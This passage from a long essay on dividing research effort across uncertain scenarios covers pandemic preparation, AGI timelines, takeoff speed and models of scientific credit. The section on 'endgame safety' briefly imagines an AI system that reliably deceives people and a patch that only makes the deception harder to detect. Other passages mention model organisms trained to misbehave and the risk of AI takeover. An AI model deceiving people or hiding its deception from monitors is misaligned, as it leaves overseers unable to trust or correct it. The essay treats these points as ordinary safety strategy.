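Freezing the samples is the only task specific to C that is worth a researcher's time. C can seem to deserve four researchers because its column totals 32 and its first four tasks, multiplied by C's probability, are worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, all above 0.34. But three of those four tasks are shared, and without them C's total is 8. The community should certainly do the shared tasks, but only once each. If it draws up separate plans for A, B and C, all three will include the masks.

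The low-hanging-fruit assumption is that every scenario has something valuable to do that takes little effort. This may be true only because the same few actions turn up in every scenario.

Brundage argued that most of the necessary actions in AI policy, including better risk assessment, serious regulation and basic safety research, are the same over any reasonable range of timelines. He made an exception for extremes, such as 1 year versus 100. One person who replied agreed that the broad goals are the same but thought the actions that serve them differ. In their view, if AGI is near, people who recruit for AI safety should look for promising technical researchers, and if it is somewhat further off, they should put more effort into building up the policy field.

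Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives more examples. Detailed plans that use techniques available today are most valuable if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Outreach to high-school students, or support for politicians in junior offices, is worth much more if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Part of this disagreement comes from how specifically people describe an action. Recruiting people helps in every scenario, for example, but recruiting sixteen-year-olds doesn't. The planner should describe each action as specifically as somebody would carry it out, and then strike off the shared ones.

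Work on one scenario can also have by-products that are useful in others. Forethought points out that research aimed at an early arrival of AGI builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. Research aimed at a later arrival also trains people, so only the difference between the two benefits counts in favour of working on the early scenario.

### The cost of finding an opportunity

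An action that takes a month to do may take years to find. Suppose a planner believes that C offers an action worth 10 that one researcher could finish in a month. At that rate the researcher would achieve 120 in a year, for an expected gain of 12. But if she first needs two years of reading and interviews, with an even chance of finding nothing, her expected gain is only about 0.24 a year. If she would add 0.34 a year elsewhere, she should work there instead.

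A short search may still be worthwhile. If two weeks of looking have a 10% chance of turning up the same action, her expected gain is about 2 a year, because she gives up so little time. She should fix the length of the search in advance and stop when the time runs out. She should publish the result, even if it is a list of dead ends, so that the next person doesn't repeat the search.

Finding useful actions usually takes more work when a scenario is hard to picture. If C is a pandemic from a known virus family, a virologist can look up what worked against related viruses. If the virus is of a kind nobody has seen, she doesn't know which samples to freeze or which drugs to test. Most of what she can think of, such as faster genetic sequencing, would also help in A and B.

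Distant scenarios are also harder to picture. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that a different part of the problem was more important, or that ordinary AI research would have solved her part anyway.

We have only guesses about how large this effect is. Cotton-Barratt asked five researchers in Oxford to estimate the ratio of present work's relevance to AI that arrives within 20 years to its relevance to AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3, with a median of 1.5. One of the five researchers thought present work was more relevant to the later scenario. A factor of 1.5 would rarely decide whether a scenario gets any researchers, because the probabilities of scenarios often differ by much more.

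### Actions that do damage if another scenario happens

Until now, work on C has been at worst useless in A and B. In reality it can make things worse there, so the planner has to add up its effects over all the scenarios:

expected value of an action = the sum of wₛ vₛ over all scenarios,

where vₛ is what the action achieves if scenario s happens, and can be negative.

Suppose an action is worth 20 if C happens but does damage of 4 if A happens. Counting only the benefit in C, its expected value is 0.1 × 20, or 2. Including the damage in A, it is 2 − 0.6 × 4, or −0.4. Because A is six times as likely as C, the action does net harm if the damage in A is more than a sixth of the benefit in C. If it does equal damage in A and B, the threshold falls to a ninth. Easy actions for unlikely scenarios therefore need the most checking, since nearly all the probability lies in other scenarios. A good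 precaution is to ask someone who works on A and someone who works on B how the action would affect their plans.

Some work could damage the community's credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort to prepare for AI arriving soon might look silly if AI didn't arrive on schedule, and that people would then pay less attention to the more likely scenario in which it comes later. He thought the community could guard against this. The danger depends on how many people are involved and how confident they sound, so the first researcher may do no harm even if the hundredth does some. Brundage had a similar worry about too much speculation over timelines, but called it the weakest of his six reasons. Someone replied that a community which acts on reputational risks this small will get used to hiding its honest views.

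An action can also change which scenario happens. In another reply to Brundage, someone suggested that timelines research could bring AGI forward by motivating people to build something they now expect to live to see. Even small changes in probability matter. In the running example, the best division under the square-root curve puts 78 people on A and 2 on C, and achieves 88 if A happens but only 14 if C does. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to C therefore lowers the expected achievement by 0.01 × (88 − 14), or 0.74, which is more than twice what an extra researcher adds.

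In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) says he declines to tell other safety researchers how he thinks developers will build AGI. Answering would take him minutes and might help their work, but if he is right, it might also bring AGI sooner and leave less time for safety research. He would rather they work on other problems until someone publishes the answer. One reader replied that engineers can't solve a problem they aren't free to discuss. Byrnes has the better argument as long as the researchers he turns away have other useful problems to work on, because they then lose little by waiting.

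### Waiting for other people or for evidence

If an action is worth 10 and there is an 80% chance that others will do it in time, doing it now adds 2. In scenario C that is an expected gain of 0.2, which is too low to justify a researcher's time, even though the action looked worthwhile before. Doing it now also frees whoever would have done it later. If that person could add 1 elsewhere in the same scenario, the total rises to 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 and the expected gain to 0.28, which is still too low.

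The planner therefore needs to know who else has a reason to act. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated* scores fields of AI safety by economic incentive, among other things. Work on model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, gets two out of five. The author expects AI companies to neglect it in favour of more profitable research, such as ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The scores are one person's judgement, but if companies will pay for a piece of safety research anyway, a small community can usually leave it to them.

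Waiting may also bring evidence about which scenario will happen. Suppose a researcher has ten working years left. Each year she spends on the right scenario is worth 1, and each year on a wrong one is worth 0. After one year everyone will learn which scenario is coming, and if she has chosen wrongly she will have to retrain. She could instead spend the first year on general preparation that leaves her ready for any of the three scenarios. The table shows her expected achievement, ignoring crowding.

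| First year | Retraining takes no time | Retraining takes 1 year | Retraining takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on A | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Start on B | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Start on C | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Prepare generally | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If switching requires no retraining, she should start on something, since even starting on C is better than waiting. Starting on A is better than waiting as long as retraining takes less than 18 months, but starting on C is better only if it takes less than about six weeks. The prospect of evidence is therefore a much stronger reason not to specialise in an unlikely scenario than in a likely one. But waiting helps only if the evidence arrives early enough to use, which it won't if the first clear sign of a pandemic is the pandemic itself.

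Ord recommended general preparation on a larger scale. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The researcher might be working on the wrong risk, for instance, or better tools might later make the job easy. Money, skills and political influence keep their value better because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or which part of it to study. Ord arrived at the factor of ten by judgement rather than calculation, drawing on a survey of AI experts from which he concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Someone who expects much less time has less to gain by waiting.

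### Leaving safety work to the end

Some people in AI safety would go further and leave most of the work until AGI is close. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that these people may lack ideas, but it also describes some logic in their view. If AI will do more and more of the research, it may be better to learn how to get safe work out of future systems than to struggle with the problems without AI's help.

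Byrnes calls work in the last moments before AGI, or just after it, "endgame safety". He accepts that some work has to wait until then, since nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before it exists. But he rejects the argument that effort should move from the present to the endgame because researchers will know more by then. They will know more, but they will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may release a system first. They also can't make up for lost years by hiring. Conceptual research can take years however many people join in, and counterintuitive ideas take further years to win broad agreement. Rapid hiring also brings in less suitable people who need training.

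Byrnes adds that early findings about safety can influence which kind of AI developers build. Once one approach is nearly finished, others have little chance of catching up. Researchers who have found a fault may also not know how to fix it. They might have a system to study that reliably deceives people, and produce only a patch that makes the deception harder to detect. Or they might discover that the whole approach is wrong when it is too late to start again.

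These objections affect different parts of the calculation. Haste and slow hiring lower the chance that others will do the work in time. If that chance is 30% instead of 80%, acting now adds 7 instead of 2. For early design decisions the chance is close to zero, because nobody can make them later, so acting now adds nearly the full 10. The objection about years of work affects how late the community can start. If a task's steps must be done in order and take six years in total, and the scenario is ten years away, the community can wait at most four years.

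Byrnes and Ord disagree most about how long such chains of steps take. Ord also saw them as a reason to start early, but it was the reason he was least sure of, because the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. Byrnes is thinking of the gradual acceptance of evolution and plate tectonics, where stubborn opponents had to die out first. That comparison is fair for persuading a whole profession, but people promoting a safety technique need to convince only the few developers who would use it, which should be quicker.

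Waiting makes more sense for large engineering projects, if AI systems will soon be able to do most of the labour. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* gives the example of a project that would take a researcher seven months today. She might do better to write a detailed proposal for it, complete ten small projects in six months, and then finish the large one with AI help in two more. This advice doesn't apply if other projects depend on the large one. As AI improves, the easiest action in a scenario can change within months, even if nobody has worked on that scenario.

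AI help is less certain for conceptual work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that people are good at judging experimental research, because it resembles ordinary science, and much worse at judging conceptual research, where they can do little except think about it. This makes conceptual work riskier to hand to AI systems. Byrnes expects the same work to take longest, so he and Carlsmith give separate reasons for starting it first, although Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to help a great deal in automating the rest. More generally, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that people can't always leave the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI systems, and they expect decisions that are hard to reverse to come in quick succession.

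Even if a project can wait for better AI systems, someone has to prepare to hand it over. The note on waiting for better systems quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much AI could speed up research. On quite optimistic assumptions, AI systems might triple the speed of research for one year and multiply it by ten for another. He thought delays in putting the systems to use, along with other difficulties in speeding up safety work, might halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years' worth of research. Researchers need to build the tools to reduce those delays before the systems arrive.

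## What each researcher should do, and why the sum can go wrong

Each researcher decides which scenario to work on, usually once every few years, and these separate decisions determine how the community is divided. Even sensible, well-informed choices can add up to a bad division.

### Choosing a plan for one career

A single researcher should normally back the one strategy where she would add the most. Ryan Kidd's exercise in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* helps people entering AI safety find it. A newcomer first writes down how likely she thinks AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, she then writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of it and estimates how much that plan would lower the chance of catastrophe. Finally, she multiplies each estimate by her probability for that date and follows the plan with the highest product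 (the argmax). Kidd wrote in 2023, so someone doing the exercise now would pick later dates.

He had in mind newcomers who come to believe that AGI is near and immediately abandon everything else for projects that matter only if it is, before they have the skills to contribute much. One person replied that people tend to overestimate how many years of experience they need, and that a few had contributed usefully in their first year.

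Suppose a student gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and considers three plans.

| Plan | Value if 2027 | Value if 2032 | Value if 2042 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join an existing project now (her plan for 2027) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Work as an engineer first (her plan for 2032) | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3.2 |
| Take a doctorate (her plan for 2042) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2.3 |

Taken literally, the exercise compares each plan only at its own date. The products are 1.0, 1.8 and 2.0, so she should take the doctorate. But if she counts what each plan achieves at all three dates, the engineering job comes first and the doctorate last. Kidd advises people who dislike risk to consider blending their plans so that they achieve something at every date. The table gives a stronger reason to do this, because the engineering job has the highest expected value even without any aversion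 to risk.

Another commenter pointed out that some plans also teach the researcher something about when AGI will arrive or how well the work suits her. The exercise leaves out this benefit because she makes each plan as if she already knew the date.

### When everyone does the same sum

Suppose 100 researchers with the same training and probabilities choose at the same time. They face the running example with square-root returns, and nobody is working on anything yet. The first researcher would add 6.0 on A, 3.0 on B and 1.0 on C, so all 100 choose A. Their expected achievement is 60, whereas the best division would give 67.8.

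A year later they reconsider. The hundredth person on A adds only 0.3, while the first on B would add 3.0, so all 100 move to B and the expected achievement falls to 30. The year after that, they all go back to A. C never gets anyone, because A or B is always empty when they choose, and an empty A or B is worth more than an empty C. Each researcher's calculation would be correct if her colleagues stayed where they were.

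The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes a similar point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines that one day in 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment by Lavoisier then reversed the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides as soon as the news arrives. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because it should have people on both sides when the evidence is so finely balanced. He is grateful for stubborn minorities, such as the few geologists who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out.

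A researcher can join such a minority without being stubborn, because she can believe that A is the most likely scenario and still work on C. Kitcher discusses this distinction between belief and pursuit, and argues that working on an idea one thinks inferior begins to look rational only when one considers what colleagues are doing. Some people may find it uncomfortable to work on a scenario they think less likely. One reply to Kidd describes someone who could do eight times as much in a scenario she thinks seven times less likely, and warns that acting on such a small advantage could cause enough inner conflict to be counterproductive.

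In practice, people do switch to whichever option ranks highest. Gavin, in *We can do better than argmax*, says that some members of the effective altruism movement have switched causes whenever the top two changed places, and that some of them have lost years this way. Kidd also foresaw the problem, and asked his readers to consider what would happen to the field if everyone followed his method. One answer was that if everyone left to do a doctorate, the community would produce less research in the meantime.

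A newcomer should therefore use the number of colleagues she expects to have when her work matters, not the number she has today. Another reply to Kidd compares what one researcher adds in a field of 300 with what she adds in a field of 1,500. She adds 2.2 times as much in the smaller field under the square-root curve, and five times as much under the logarithm.

### Taking turns, drawing lots and following orders

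The researchers could avoid crowding into one scenario by choosing in turn, using a public list of who is doing what, by choosing at random in the right proportions, or by letting someone assign them. The table applies these methods to the running example.

| How the 100 researchers choose | A | B | C | Expected achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, on the same information | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 |
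| In turn, from a list that is always current | 78 | 20 | 2 | 67.8 |
| In turn, from a list updated after every 20 people | 60 | 20 | 20 | 64.4 |
| At random, in the right proportions | about 78 | about 20 | about 2 | 67.6 on average |
| By order of a well-informed director | 78 | 20 | 2 | 67.8 |

Taking turns works because it places researchers one at a time, each where she adds most. Nobody has to know the best division in advance or think about anyone but herself. But the list of who works on what has to be current. If it updates only after every 20 people, the third group of 20 sees nobody on C, where the first researcher would add 1.0, and all 20 go there. C ends up with ten times as many people as it should have, and the community loses the equivalent of about ten researchers. The list should include people who have decided to move but haven't started yet.

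Each researcher can choose at random, going to A with a probability of 78%, to B with 20% and to C with 2%. She doesn't need to know what anyone else is doing. There is a 13% chance that nobody goes to C, but the whole community loses less to chance than the work of one researcher. All the researchers need to know the right proportions, though, and they have to follow the result of their random choice. Following it is easier than it sounds, because near the best division each researcher would add about the same wherever she went.

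Gavin recommends something similar, based on a function called softmax, which turns estimates of how good the options are into shares. For example, someone choosing restaurants might go to the best about 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the third best 5%. A "temperature" controls how widely the choices spread. With the first researcher's values of 6, 3 and 1 and a temperature of 2, softmax gives 77, 17 and 6, which achieves 67.4.

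This is close to the best division, but only because the temperature happens to suit the example. Gavin proposes starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the community learns more, until nearly everyone is working on the top option. That makes sense if people are spreading out to explore options they don't yet understand. It doesn't help with crowding, which makes putting everyone on A a mistake in the running example even though the researchers know every probability and every curve. Gavin concedes that perfectly coordinated people could get the same benefits by maximising, if they took account of crowding and personal fit. In practice, he says, most people rely on rankings from a few central sources and add a little noise for personal fit.

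He also points out that if a community admires only those who work on its top option, people working on other options will be tempted to adjust their beliefs until their own option ranks first, for example by deciding that AGI is further away. Once they accept that some people should work on the second-best option, they can say openly that it is second best.

A director, unlike the other methods, can send 30 people to C together. This matters if C needs that many before it achieves much, because nobody choosing in turn will go first. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a related "problem of marginalism" for donors, whose usual reasoning assumes that benefits grow smoothly with the size of a project. However, a director also needs to know what each person is good at, and her mistakes affect the whole community. Real funders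 have much less control. Agencies such as the US National Science Foundation do pay to draw scientists into neglected areas, but the philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), considers their power minuscule compared with that of an imaginary Superintendent of science.

For most research communities, a public list and a funder who fills the obvious gaps would probably capture most of the benefit.

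### Entering a field by its average value

So far the researchers have gone where they would add most. Suppose they instead go where the average person achieves most, and that there are two fields. In total, x people achieve 10x − 0.1x² in field A or 4x in field B. These totals already include the weights.

With x people on A, the average value per person there is 10 − 0.1x. If they share the credit equally, newcomers keep joining until this average falls to 4, the value per person on B, at x = 60. The 60 people on A then achieve 240 and the 40 on B achieve 160, for a total of 400. The marginal value on A is 10 − 0.2x, which falls to 4 at x = 30. With 30 people on A and 70 on B, the two groups achieve 210 and 280, for a total of 490.

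If field A did not exist, all 100 people would work on B and achieve 400, so by following the average, the community has lost the whole benefit of having a second field. A would achieve more with 50 people than with 60, because the newcomers get in each other's way. The researchers don't notice this because each one's share on A is at least the 4 she could get on B.

The economist Scott Gordon found this pattern among fishermen. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces his theory to a survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in 1951. The number of fishermen and traps had risen substantially, the catch had not grown for years, and wages were low, particularly in the lobster fishery. Gordon concluded that a newcomer looks at the average catch and ignores how much he reduces everyone else's. Boats keep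 arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) attributes most problems of overfishing to the sea, which belongs to nobody, yielding no rent, or surplus above cost.

In the example, the 4 that a person could achieve on B corresponds to the cost of fishing. The surplus from A is 90 with 30 people and zero with 60. Gordon's theory led governments to introduce tradable fishing quotas. A funder can't easily limit entry to a research field, but it can pay people to work elsewhere. If everyone on B received credit worth an extra 3, newcomers would stop joining A when its average fell to 7, which happens at 30 people.

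Researchers who don't care about credit can make the same mistake. A researcher might naturally estimate her impact by dividing the chance that her field prevents a disaster by the number of people in the field. This gives the average impact per person rather than what she would add.

Following the average does no harm if it exceeds the marginal value by the same factor in every field. This happens when all the curves are power functions with the same exponent. If a field achieves w xᵃ, its average is w xᵃ⁻¹ and its marginal value is a times that. Under the square-root curve, the average is always twice the marginal value, so people split 78, 20 and 2 whichever one they follow. In the two-field example, the average equals the marginal value on B but is well above it on A, so too many people choose A.

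### Competing for a prize

Kitcher applied this kind of reasoning to scientists in 1990. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. One method uses X-rays, and the other uses guesswork and models built from toy parts. Everyone agrees that an individual is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so all the chemists use them, and they "are still working on the problem".

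In a neighbouring country the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone who used it has the same chance of winning, so each chemist compares the methods' chances of success divided by the number of people using them, which is again the average value. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which simplifies his algebra and also matches scenarios of which only one can occur.

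His first returns curve is exponential. With n people, method i succeeds with probability

pᵢ(1 − exp(−kn)),

where pᵢ is its chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If N people are available and p₁ is larger than p₂, the best number on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The community should use both methods if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This holds when the methods are similar enough in promise, the workforce is large enough, or the response to effort is quick enough.

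With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3, k = 1/20 and 100 chemists, the best division puts 57 on X-rays and 43 on the other method, and it succeeds 83% of the time. The prize-seekers settle at 72 and 28 and succeed 81% of the time. The high-minded chemists, who all use X-rays, succeed only 60% of the time. Kitcher concludes that ambition can make a community more successful than the pure pursuit of truth, and that scientific institutions may be able to use it.

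Competition for a prize is good at drawing people to a strong second option, but it may leave a weak third one empty even when some people should work on it. Suppose we add a third method with p₃ = 0.1. The best division is now 50, 36 and 14, and succeeds 85% of the time. But the first person to try the third method would have only a 0.5% chance of the prize, compared with 0.8% for each of the 72 people on the first. None of the prize-seekers tries it, so the group's chance of success stays at 81%.

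Kitcher's second curve starts flat. Suppose a method reaches its full chance of success, pᵢ, with 30 people, and that with n people its chance is pᵢ(3t² − 2t³), where t = n/30. If all 100 chemists work on the first method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched to the second method alone would have a 0.1% chance, so everybody stays, even though dividing the community would raise its chance of success from 60% to 90%.

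Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory director to move people together. If eight move, each has a chance of nearly 0.7%. Others then gain by following them, until 67 people are on the first method and 33 on the second. A smaller laboratory would be worse off if it moved. He therefore sees some value in directors who can decide what their graduate students work on. Researchers could instead pledge to switch only if enough others do, though he doesn't mention this.

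### Credit for being first

Scientists usually give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens explains this priority rule as a way of dividing scientists among research programmes for society's benefit. He argues that it suits cases where a second success adds little to the first.

We can see why from the earlier example of researchers who each have an independent 2% chance of solving a problem. If the community rewarded every success equally, a newcomer would expect the same reward however many people were already working on the problem, so nothing would discourage crowding. Under the priority rule, each of 50 equally fast researchers has a 1.3% chance of being first. That is closer than 2% to the 0.7 percentage points that the fiftieth researcher adds to the chance of a solution, but it is still too high,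 because the priority rule rewards each of them for the average contribution.

The priority rule can also give too little credit for a second discovery. Strevens notes that two cures for the same disease may help partly different patients, so a second cure has some value, though less than the first. The same is true of a second vaccine. *Herding and the quest for credit* examines several ways the rule can leave one programme with far too many researchers.

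Scientists often complain that some questions bring more credit than they deserve, and that famous researchers get more credit than others for the same contribution, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren (2011) studied both complaints in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*. In their model, each researcher picks a project and competes for credit with everyone else who picked it. If a project's credit is proportional to its importance and those who succeed share it equally, the resulting division of researchers is generally not the best one, though it always achieves more than half as much as the best. Giving extra credit to certain projects or to certain researchers can correct the division.

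Suppose there are two researchers and two projects, and that anyone who works on a project has a 50% chance of success. Project A is worth 10 and project B is worth 6. If both researchers choose A, it succeeds 75% of the time and each expects credit of 3.75. A researcher who moved to B would expect only 3, so both stay, even though working on separate projects would raise their expected total from 7.5 to 8.

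One solution is to exaggerate the importance of B. If success on B brings credit of 8 instead of 6, moving there is worth 4, and one of the researchers moves. The other solution is to give the more famous researcher all the credit for A whenever both succeed. The junior researcher then gets credit for A only if she succeeds and the famous one fails, which is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, exactly what she adds to the project. Working on B is worth 3 to her, so she moves.

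The second solution works with any number of researchers, as long as they all have the same chance of success on a given project. Each person's credit depends only on those above her in the ranking, so the researchers divide themselves as if they had chosen in turn, with the most famous going first. The ranking does not have to reflect merit. But this solution disadvantages junior researchers, who may leave the field if they keep losing credit for work that succeeded.

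### What the credit models leave out

All these models assume that researchers know roughly how many people are on each project and how its chance of success changes with one more. The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, and *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010) deals with the models' simplifying assumptions. Kitcher had defended his assumptions as normal idealisation, since scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are using some method. That may be enough to notice that A is crowded, but it is hardly enough to tell whether C should have two people or fourteen.

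Weisberg's own model, in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose height is their value. Scientists don't know the landscape's shape in advance and learn it by exploring. This seems a better description of an empty scenario, where the first researcher's main task may be to find out whether there is anything useful to do.

Another objection is that a claimed discovery may be wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages researchers from checking whether they do. A community preparing for a disaster should take this seriously, because it may not learn that a result was false until it needs to use it.

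Prizes also work badly for research on scenarios. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. But if a pandemic has a 10% probability, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever learns whether the preparations would have worked. The community then has to award credit on other grounds, such as publications or colleagues' opinions. These are likely to favour scenario A, which has the most people to read and praise the work.

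Researchers who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe have no reason to leave the best division once they have reached it, because none of them can improve the total by moving. Kitcher's prize-seekers would leave it at once in the two-field example, because the average on A would be 7 and only 4 on B. People with a shared aim need better information about each other, and people who compete for credit may also need different rewards.

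### Differences in skill

Kitcher left differences in talent out of his model, and so far the researchers in the running example have been identical. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of this literature, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing research come from using differences between people.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 researchers specialise in C's virus family. They are as productive as anyone on C, but only a tenth as productive as the others on A or B. The best division is then 72 on A, 18 on B and all 10 specialists on C, for an expected achievement of 66.8. Judged by head count alone, C seems to have five times as many people as it should, but moving eight of the specialists to restore the division of 78, 20 and 2 would lower the expected achievement to 65.3. Conversely, a scenario can look neglected because few people could contribute to it.

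A planner who wants to know whether a division is wrong should therefore ask what particular researchers would add if they moved to another scenario. The number of researchers working on each scenario is a reasonable guide only when most of them could work on any of the three.

Assigning the most able person to the most likely scenario also isn't always best. Suppose A and C each have room for one more researcher. Ana would have an expected gain of 6 on A and 5 on C, while Ben would have 5 on A and 1 on C. Ana is better than Ben at both, but the total is 7 with Ana on A and Ben on C, and 10 if they swap. Economists would say that Ana has a comparative advantage in C, because she gives up only 1 by working on it instead of A, while Ben would give up 4.

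Taking turns can miss this. If Ana chooses first, she takes A and leaves Ben with C. The order of choosing can matter when people have different skills, though not when they are identical, so people who choose in turn should also look for swaps afterwards. Ana wouldn't think of moving on her own, since she is more useful in A than in C. To see the benefit of a swap, she has to know that Ben could replace her.

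Differences in skill make it less likely that everyone chooses the same scenario. If the 100 people who did Kidd's exercise had varied training, their estimates of their own impact would differ, and some would choose B or C without coordinating. But Kidd warns against adjusting one's probabilities to justify a plan one already prefers, and estimates of personal fit are just as easy to adjust. These estimates may also favour the crowded scenario, since most researchers trained there and have never tried anything else. One of the replies to Kidd suggests testing one's fit early, with an internship or a small published project, before committing years to a plan.

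## The argument applied to when and how advanced AI arrives

If advanced AI arrives early, people will have done less work to prepare for it than if it arrives late, because they will have had less time. Only people who are already working on the problem or about to start can help if it arrives in 2028, whereas by 2045 a much larger field will have had two decades to prepare, and governments will probably have joined in. Under diminishing returns, an extra researcher therefore adds more if AI arrives early, which can outweigh a low probability of early arrival.

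People in AI safety discuss this in terms of **neglectedness** and **leverage**. Neglectedness is how little work everyone else does on a problem, now and in future. Leverage is how much a given effort achieves if a given scenario happens, regardless of how likely that scenario is. People in the field agree that early arrival is more neglected, but they disagree about whether it has more leverage, because the arrival date changes other things too.

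### Early and late arrival

Cotton-Barratt turned the argument into a model in 2015. He compared two scenarios, human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") and human-level AI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He treated safety as a problem of unknown difficulty with logarithmic returns, so an extra year of work adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The value of extra work on "soon" (S) relative to "later" (L) is

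(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S),

where p is the probability of the scenario and n is how relevant present work will turn out to be.

Since r includes future work, counting today's researchers isn't enough to measure neglectedness. Two scenarios with ten researchers each today can differ greatly in r if one leaves fifty more years for others to join.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from his Oxford colleagues. Their median guesses were 1.5 for relevance, 0.22 for probability and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though his colleagues thought late arrival more than four times as likely.

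This model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that the total grows exponentially and that anyone who raises it by 1% now keeps it 1% higher for good. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success however large the total is, so the date of arrival doesn't affect the benefit. The benefit depends on the percentage by which one researcher raises the total, and therefore on how much work people have done so far. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work. Extra work on early arrival is then worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on late arrival, which makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable in this model.

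Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario was several orders of magnitude better to work on, and that the field should perhaps do somewhat more to prepare for early arrival. He also thought that people preparing for late arrival should mainly try to attract others to the work, because in the second model the value of their work comes from doing so.

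The guesses varied so much that combining the lowest for each ratio in the first model gives about 0.1, while combining the highest gives about 150. He acknowledged that the shape of the returns curve matters almost as much. Under the square-root curve, an extra year adds an amount proportional to 1/√r, so ten times as much work lowers its value by a factor of only 3.2. The median guesses then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, and the preference for early arrival disappears.

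Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for extra effort. Suppose a scenario is equally likely to get 100 or 1,000 researcher-years of work. Cotton-Barratt notes that the right calculation is to average 1/100 and 1/1,000, which gives 0.0055. This is three times the 0.0018 we get by dividing 1 by the average of 550 researcher-years, because an extra year is so valuable if few others work on the scenario.

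He also considered which way people would err if nobody calculated how to divide the work. People like problems that are close and concrete, which favours work on early arrival. But if early arrival has a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99% of cases it will look in hindsight as though it never had any chance. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. He thought this second effect was stronger, so early arrival would get too few people.

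### Fast and slow takeoff

The same reasoning applies to how AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) looked at the time between AI that roughly matches humans and AI that far exceeds them in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a post for the Global Priorities Project. A fast takeoff takes months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades.

In a slow takeoff, safety researchers can study something close to the dangerous system, which could make their work several times more valuable. The wider public would also see the danger coming, and might do hundreds of times as much work on it as people had done before. In a fast takeoff, the world has to rely mostly on work done beforehand.

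Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, and a slow one would allow 100 times as much total work. Under logarithmic returns, research done today is worth 100 × 0.2/0.8, or 25 times as much if it prepares for a fast takeoff rather than a slow one. Under square-root returns, it is worth 2.5 times as much. Early work should therefore prepare for the less likely scenario in both cases, though the case for doing so is overwhelming only under logarithmic returns.

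Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy that could affect how fast takeoff is. Safety researchers had argued against AI modelled on the brain because it would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But if nobody understands such a system, it may also be less able to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone who takes a fast takeoff for granted will miss this benefit. A technical researcher whose work only helps in one scenario can treat the weights on the scenarios as fixed, but someone advising the field on what kind of AI to build can't, because that advice could change how likely each scenario is.

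### What the future is worth on different dates

In January 2026, Forethought published a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor on why early arrival might not have more leverage than later arrival. They consider three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk that AI systems take over. But a later date leaves more time to gather money and researchers, and to understand the problem.

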